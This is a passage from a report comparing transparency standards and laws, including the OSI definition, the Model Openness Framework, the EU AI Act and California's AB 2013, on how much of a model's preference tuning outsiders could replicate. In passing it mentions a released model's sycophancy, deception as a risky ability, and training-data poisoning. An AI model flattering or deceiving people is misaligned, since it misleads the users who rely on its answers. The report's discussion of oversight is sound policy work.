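| Zero-knowledge proof | Nobody | Nobody, if the proof system is sound |
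| Attested hardware | Nobody outside the protected area | The processor's manufacturer |

The training proofs described here have not been demonstrated for preference tuning at the scale of a leading chat model. They have been tested on small pretraining runs, fine-tuning and the evaluation of finished checkpoints.

### Which claims each approach can settle

| A developer's claim | From the weights | Through confidential disclosure |
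|---|---|---|
| The model derives from a particular base model | Usually, if the base model is public | Yes |
| DPO favoured one kind of answer over another | Yes, with the reference model | Yes, if an auditor can run both checkpoints |
| Preference tuning raised a score by 10 points | Only with the earlier checkpoint | Yes, if the auditor can confirm which checkpoint came first |
| The developer used this exact file of preference pairs | No | Partly today; fully only with a proof or attestation of the whole run |
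| People marked the pairs | No | Only by investigating how the developer collected them |
| No other company's model wrote any training answers | No, though recited text could provide evidence against it | Only for the data and stages that the auditor can trace |

The last claim is the hardest because it covers the model's whole history. Even a perfect proof of the DPO stage would start from the SFT checkpoint, so it wouldn't show how the developer made that checkpoint. Auditors who checked only preference tuning could therefore approve every pair and still miss a habit that came mainly from the SFT data, as the odd fan fiction probably did.

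## What standards and laws ask developers to document

No current standard or law guarantees that outsiders can repeat a developer's preference tuning. The top class of the Model Openness Framework, a voluntary scheme, comes closest. A release that fully met that class's requirements should let outsiders rerun DPO, though probably not reinforcement learning against a reward model. Laws in the European Union and California require much less, and the information they make public is mainly a summary of the training data.

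A hypothetical developer buys 100,000 human comparisons from a vendor, trains a reward model on them, uses that model to tune a chat model with PPO, and publishes the final weights. Anything else it would have to release depends on the standard or law.

### The Open Source AI Definition

*The Open Source AI Definition*, published by the Open Source Initiative (OSI), requires developers of an open source AI system to release the model's parameters and the complete code for training and running it, including the settings. They must also give enough information about the training data that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". This wording comes from the second release candidate, and BigDATAwire (2024) quotes the same data requirement from the final version of October 2024.

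The definition's goal is roughly right, because building an equivalent system from a description is a replication. How much outsiders get depends on the type of training data. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* sorts training data into four classes. The examples in the last column apply these classes to preference tuning.

| Class | What the developer must do | Possible example |
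|---|---|---|
| Open | Share the data | Pairs whose prompts and answers carry no restrictions |
| Public | Say where to find the data | Prompts from a public website |
| Obtainable | Say where to get the data, even for a fee | Comparisons that a vendor sells to anyone |
| Unshareable | Describe the data in detail | Conversations that contain users' medical details |

If the vendor's contract forbids publication, the hypothetical developer would probably call its comparisons unshareable. OSI's examples of unshareable data involve privacy, copyright and Indigenous knowledge. A contract is a weaker reason because the developer chose to sign it, and the definition doesn't settle whether such a contract makes data unshareable. If it does, outsiders would get the labelling procedures, filters, code and settings, but would have to buy their own comparisons.

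The definition doesn't mention reward models. Its code requirement should cover the program that trained a reward model, but its parameters requirement seems to apply only to the system the developer releases. It lists intermediate checkpoints only as an example of what a developer might include, so an outsider could have to repeat the supervised fine-tuning to reach the starting point of preference tuning.

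OSI acknowledges that its definition doesn't require full reproducibility, and defends this mainly on legal grounds. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) points out that patients may agree to let developers train on their records but not publish them, and that EU copyright law allows some training on protected works without allowing redistribution. These are good reasons to exempt medical records and web pages, but weaker reasons to exempt most preference pairs.

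Others want a stricter rule. The team behind the European Open Source AI Index wrote *Why open source generative AI must include full access to training data sources*. According to a forum comment by jomaris, G7 ministers approved terms in May 2026 that excuse developers from publishing training data only when publication is legally or technically impossible. The comment is thin evidence of what the ministers agreed, and developers could still argue about whether a contract makes publication impossible.

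Nobody certifies compliance, because OSI doesn't review individual systems. When volunteers tested the definition, Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed. Pythia and T5 had no preference tuning to document, so their results don't show how well the definition works for that kind of training.

### The Model Openness Framework

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes everything in the class below.

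- **Class III** requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report, evaluation results and short descriptions of the model and data.
- **Class II** adds the code for training and evaluation, including any reinforcement-learning code, and the evaluation data.
- **Class I** adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, log files, and checkpoints from key stages of training.

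The framework's datasets include data for "alignment using reinforcement learning techniques" and annotators' labels. The invented developer would therefore have to publish all 100,000 comparisons to reach Class I, the top class. It could release them under a restrictive licence, but it couldn't just describe them, so a vendor contract that forbids publication would seem to rule out Class I.

A Class I release of a model tuned with DPO should contain nearly everything needed to rerun the tuning. Outsiders would have the preference pairs, the code and the logs, plus the reference model if the developer treats the end of supervised fine-tuning as a key stage. PPO is harder to reproduce because the framework doesn't require the reward model's weights. Outsiders could train a new reward model on the published comparisons, but it wouldn't give quite the same rewards.

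A replicator who wanted to collect new comparisons would also lack the annotators' instructions. The framework recommends that developers describe how they collected the data but doesn't mention the instructions. Information about a model's lineage is optional. Every release must include a configuration file, but its post-training field is a line of text, and "RLHF" would be an acceptable entry.

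Developers classify their own releases, and the framework relies on other people to dispute false claims. This is reasonable for missing files, which anyone can notice, but a missing dataset is harder to spot if the developer never mentioned using it.

### The European Open Source AI Index

*Opening up ChatGPT* (Liesenfeld, Lopez and Dingemanse, 2023), an earlier study by the team behind the index, assessed 15 open alternatives to ChatGPT on 13 features, with "RLHF data" and "RLHF weights" scored separately. At most half of the projects shared the RLHF data.

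The European Open Source AI Index, hosted at Radboud University, now uses broader headings. It scores the data and weights of the base model separately from those of the "end user model", the version people chat with. This keeps a developer from hiding closed fine-tuning data behind open pretraining data, or the reverse. But supervised examples and preference pairs share one heading, and no heading covers the checkpoint between supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. A model could therefore get full marks for both sets of weights even if outsiders can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

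The standard for data is also fairly easy to meet. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, distinguishes four kinds of disclosure: a list of sources, the exact mixture, the filtering method and the full dataset. Any one of them satisfies the index. The invented developer might meet the standard by listing the vendor as a source, which would help someone check rights but not repeat the training. Blankvoort acknowledges this problem and advises readers to check whether the data are open enough for their purpose.

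He is stricter when a developer starts from a model that someone else has already fine-tuned, and requires the datasets from every fine-tuning stage to be open. Readers could then see a gap in an earlier stage, which they would miss if the developer described only the last one.

In the index's August 2026 ranking, Olmo 3 is fourth, behind YuLan-Mini, Apertus and BLOOMZ. BLOOMZ, an older model from the BigScience project, had supervised fine-tuning but no preference tuning, so it had no preference pairs to disclose. The ranking is a useful guide to which releases are generally open, but readers interested in preference tuning would still have to examine each release individually.

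### A list written to reveal risks

Casper and colleagues wrote the only list discussed here that deals specifically with RLHF. They chose details that "could be indicative of risks" and did not aim to let others repeat the training.

| Part | What they want developers to disclose |
|---|---|
| Human feedback | The pretraining data, how the developer selected and trained evaluators, how it chose the examples, the type of feedback, and checks on quality and agreement |
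| Reward model | The loss function, the treatment of disagreement between evaluators, and test results |
| Policy | Test results, including risky abilities such as deceiving people |
| Safety measures | Audits, expected failures, and plans for monitoring and correcting them |

The hypothetical developer could disclose all of this without releasing any preference comparisons or code. The list also doesn't include $\beta$, the PPO settings or any checkpoints, so it is nearly useless for rerunning the tuning.

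It covers where the labels came from better than the Model Openness Framework does. If the evaluators' politics had biased a model, rerunning the tuning on the same labels would reproduce the bias without showing its source. A record of how the developer chose its evaluators would at least give outsiders a hypothesis to test.

The list's purpose also affects who needs to see the answers. Casper and colleagues worry that some details could help others build dangerous systems, and suggest giving those to auditors privately. Private disclosure can alert the people responsible for controlling a risk, but it doesn't let outsiders reproduce the work.

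### Conference checklists

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every paper. Researchers answer each question "Yes", "No" or "NA" (not applicable) and briefly justify each answer. The questions cover data and code, training settings, error bars and computing resources. Researchers may answer "No" on code, and under the guidelines reviewers can't reject a paper simply for omitting code unless it is central to the contribution, as with a new open-source benchmark.

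*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) shows how this works in practice. The team, at Google DeepMind, developed a reward model that adapts to individual people. They answered "No" to the question about data and code because their training scripts are "deeply integrated with the proprietary infrastructure". But they used a public model, Gemma 1.1 2B, and two public datasets, and they published the scores that eight public reward models gave to the answers in one of those datasets. They also described their settings and averaged most results over five runs.

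An outsider could probably replicate the main findings from this, but repeating the exact runs would be harder because small details often appear only in code. Barreto and colleagues also answered "No" on computing resources, explaining that the demands of their techniques are well understood. This is an honest use of the checklist, but it shows that a completed checklist can leave significant gaps.

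The checklist is unusually demanding about human annotators. For crowdsourcing and research with human subjects, it asks for the full text of the instructions and details of pay. Barreto and colleagues marked this "NA" because they simulated people's preferences with other models. The invented developer would struggle to justify the same answer. But like any company, it would have to complete the checklist only if it submitted a paper, not if it published a technical report on its own website.

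### The EU AI Act

Article 53 of the AI Act sets duties for providers of general-purpose AI models, a category that includes most large chat models. Every provider must publish a summary of the content it used for training. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

That purpose doesn't require much technical detail. In a presentation, the AI Office (2025), the part of the Commission that oversees these rules, describes the summary as "comprehensive in its scope rather than technically detailed", with due regard for trade secrets. The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) starts with the provider, the model, the types of data and their overall size. Providers must complete it before putting a model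 on the EU market.

The Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets "a common minimal baseline" that covers data from all stages of training, including fine-tuning and alignment, so preference data are included. Providers also identify the models that generated their synthetic data, which could help outsiders trace behaviors like Olmo 3's sycophancy. But providers don't have to say which model wrote the preferred answers and which wrote the rejected ones, and the summary doesn't include the pairs, the annotators' instructions or the judge's prompts.

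The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market then have until 2 August 2027, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). The later date would apply, for example, to DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, but not to Kimi K3, released in July 2026.

Article 53 also requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. It must describe the training methods, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the model is designed to optimize for, where the data came from, and the evaluation results. For the invented developer, that should include some account of the reward model. An official could learn a lot about how the tuning worked from this documentation, but a description wouldn't be enough to rerun it, and outsiders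 have no right to see the documentation.

Many open-weight developers don't have to keep this documentation. The Act exempts providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, its architecture and information on how to use it. They must still provide the public summary and have a copyright policy. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe the models' alignment and fine-tuning where applicable.

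The licence matters too. Kimi K3's licence probably doesn't qualify because it has special terms for large companies. Developers who aren't sure which articles apply to them can use the interactive application that comes with the guide *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*.

Under the exemption, a small developer that publishes its weights under an open licence may legally keep fewer records of preference tuning than one that publishes nothing, even though the weights don't contain what the missing records would show. OSI's definition would be a better condition for the exemption, since it requires training code and labelling procedures as well as weights.

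Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by requesting documents, evaluating models, and fining a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Strict enforcement could make the summaries more accurate, but Article 53 doesn't require anyone to publish the preference pairs.

### California's AB 2013

AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, the approximate number of data points, the types of labels, any cleaning or processing, and whether the data include copyrighted material or personal information. It must also state whether the developer used synthetic data.

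The law counts fine-tuning as training, so it appears to cover preference data. The invented developer could probably comply by writing that it had bought about 100,000 comparisons and that each label marks the preferred answer. Outsiders would learn that people had supplied the labels, but little that would help them collect similar ones.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court in December 2025. It argued that the disclosures would destroy the value of its trade secrets and compel it to speak, in violation of the US Constitution. The strength of the trade-secret argument depends on how much detail the law requires. A sentence like the invented developer's would give rivals very little. A detailed account of sources and processing would be more useful to researchers, and xAI would have a better case against having to publish it.

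### The instruments compared

"Not named" means that the instrument has no specific requirement, although a developer might include the item voluntarily.

| Instrument | Data | Labelling instructions | Reward signal | Settings | Code | Checkpoints | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI Definition | Shared where possible, otherwise described | Procedures | Training code only | Yes | Yes | Final; earlier ones optional | Test code |
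| Model Openness Framework, Class I | Yes | Not named | Training code only | Through code and logs | Yes | Final and key stages | Results, code and data |
| European Open Source AI Index | Any of four kinds of disclosure | Not named | Not named | Not named | Yes | Base and final | Model card |
| Casper and colleagues' list | Description | Selection and training of evaluators | Loss and test results | Reward-model loss only | No | No | Results |
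| NeurIPS checklist | Yes, or a justified "No" | Full text for research with people | Not named | Yes, or a justified "No" | Yes, or a justified "No" | Not named | Methods and error bars |
| AI Act, public summary | Summary | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| AI Act, documentation for authorities | Description | Not named | Description | Main design choices | Not named | Not named | Results |
| AB 2013 | Summary | Types of labels | No | No | No | No | No |

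Combining these standards and laws would solve some of these problems. A Class I release that also included the full annotator instructions, as NeurIPS asks, would support a good replication with new annotators. But none of the standards or laws clearly requires developers to release the reward model's weights or state the exact version and prompts of a hosted judge. These omissions matter more as developers move from DPO to reinforcement learning.

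### Whether the rules should be binding

Casper and colleagues support making transparency standards part of AI governance, possibly with mandatory independent audits, because they argue that competition gives developers reasons to cut corners on safety. Jordan Maris, policy analyst at the Open Source Initiative, argues in the organization's report that companies building on someone else's model need information about its data to check for bias, copyright problems and deliberate poisoning, and that they may be legally liable for mistakes. The lower scores in the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index suggest that voluntary disclosure isn't reliable, though this evidence is weaker.

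Developers such as xAI oppose compulsory disclosure because they want to protect trade secrets, but some supporters of openness also object. In *Explaining the concept of Data information*, the Open Source Initiative argues that compulsory release of datasets would put open developers at a disadvantage, because they would face privacy and copyright problems that closed developers avoid by publishing nothing. A rule that applied to both would remove that disadvantage, but the privacy and copyright problems would remain.

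Open Future's *Copyright challenges in open source AI development in the European Union* (2026) describes how existing law already forces public-interest developers to either use scarce money and computing power to handle copyright holders' opt-outs, which come in no standard format, or risk serious legal liability. The study concerns pretraining, but it is a good reason to keep new duties simple for small teams. Open Future isn't against disclosure in general, and its *Sufficiently detailed* (2024) proposed how to implement the AI Act's summary.

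Liesenfeld and colleagues see regulation as an important check on companies, but they also think the threat of it encourages companies to keep their systems secret. A law that applied only to open-weight models would make this worse, since a developer could avoid it by not releasing its weights.

A binding rule could start with configuration files, annotator instructions and judge prompts, which raise few privacy or copyright problems. To protect trade secrets, it could require developers to deposit these records with a regulator at release and publish them after a fixed period, such as two years. Researchers would have to wait, but the deposit would preserve the records until then.
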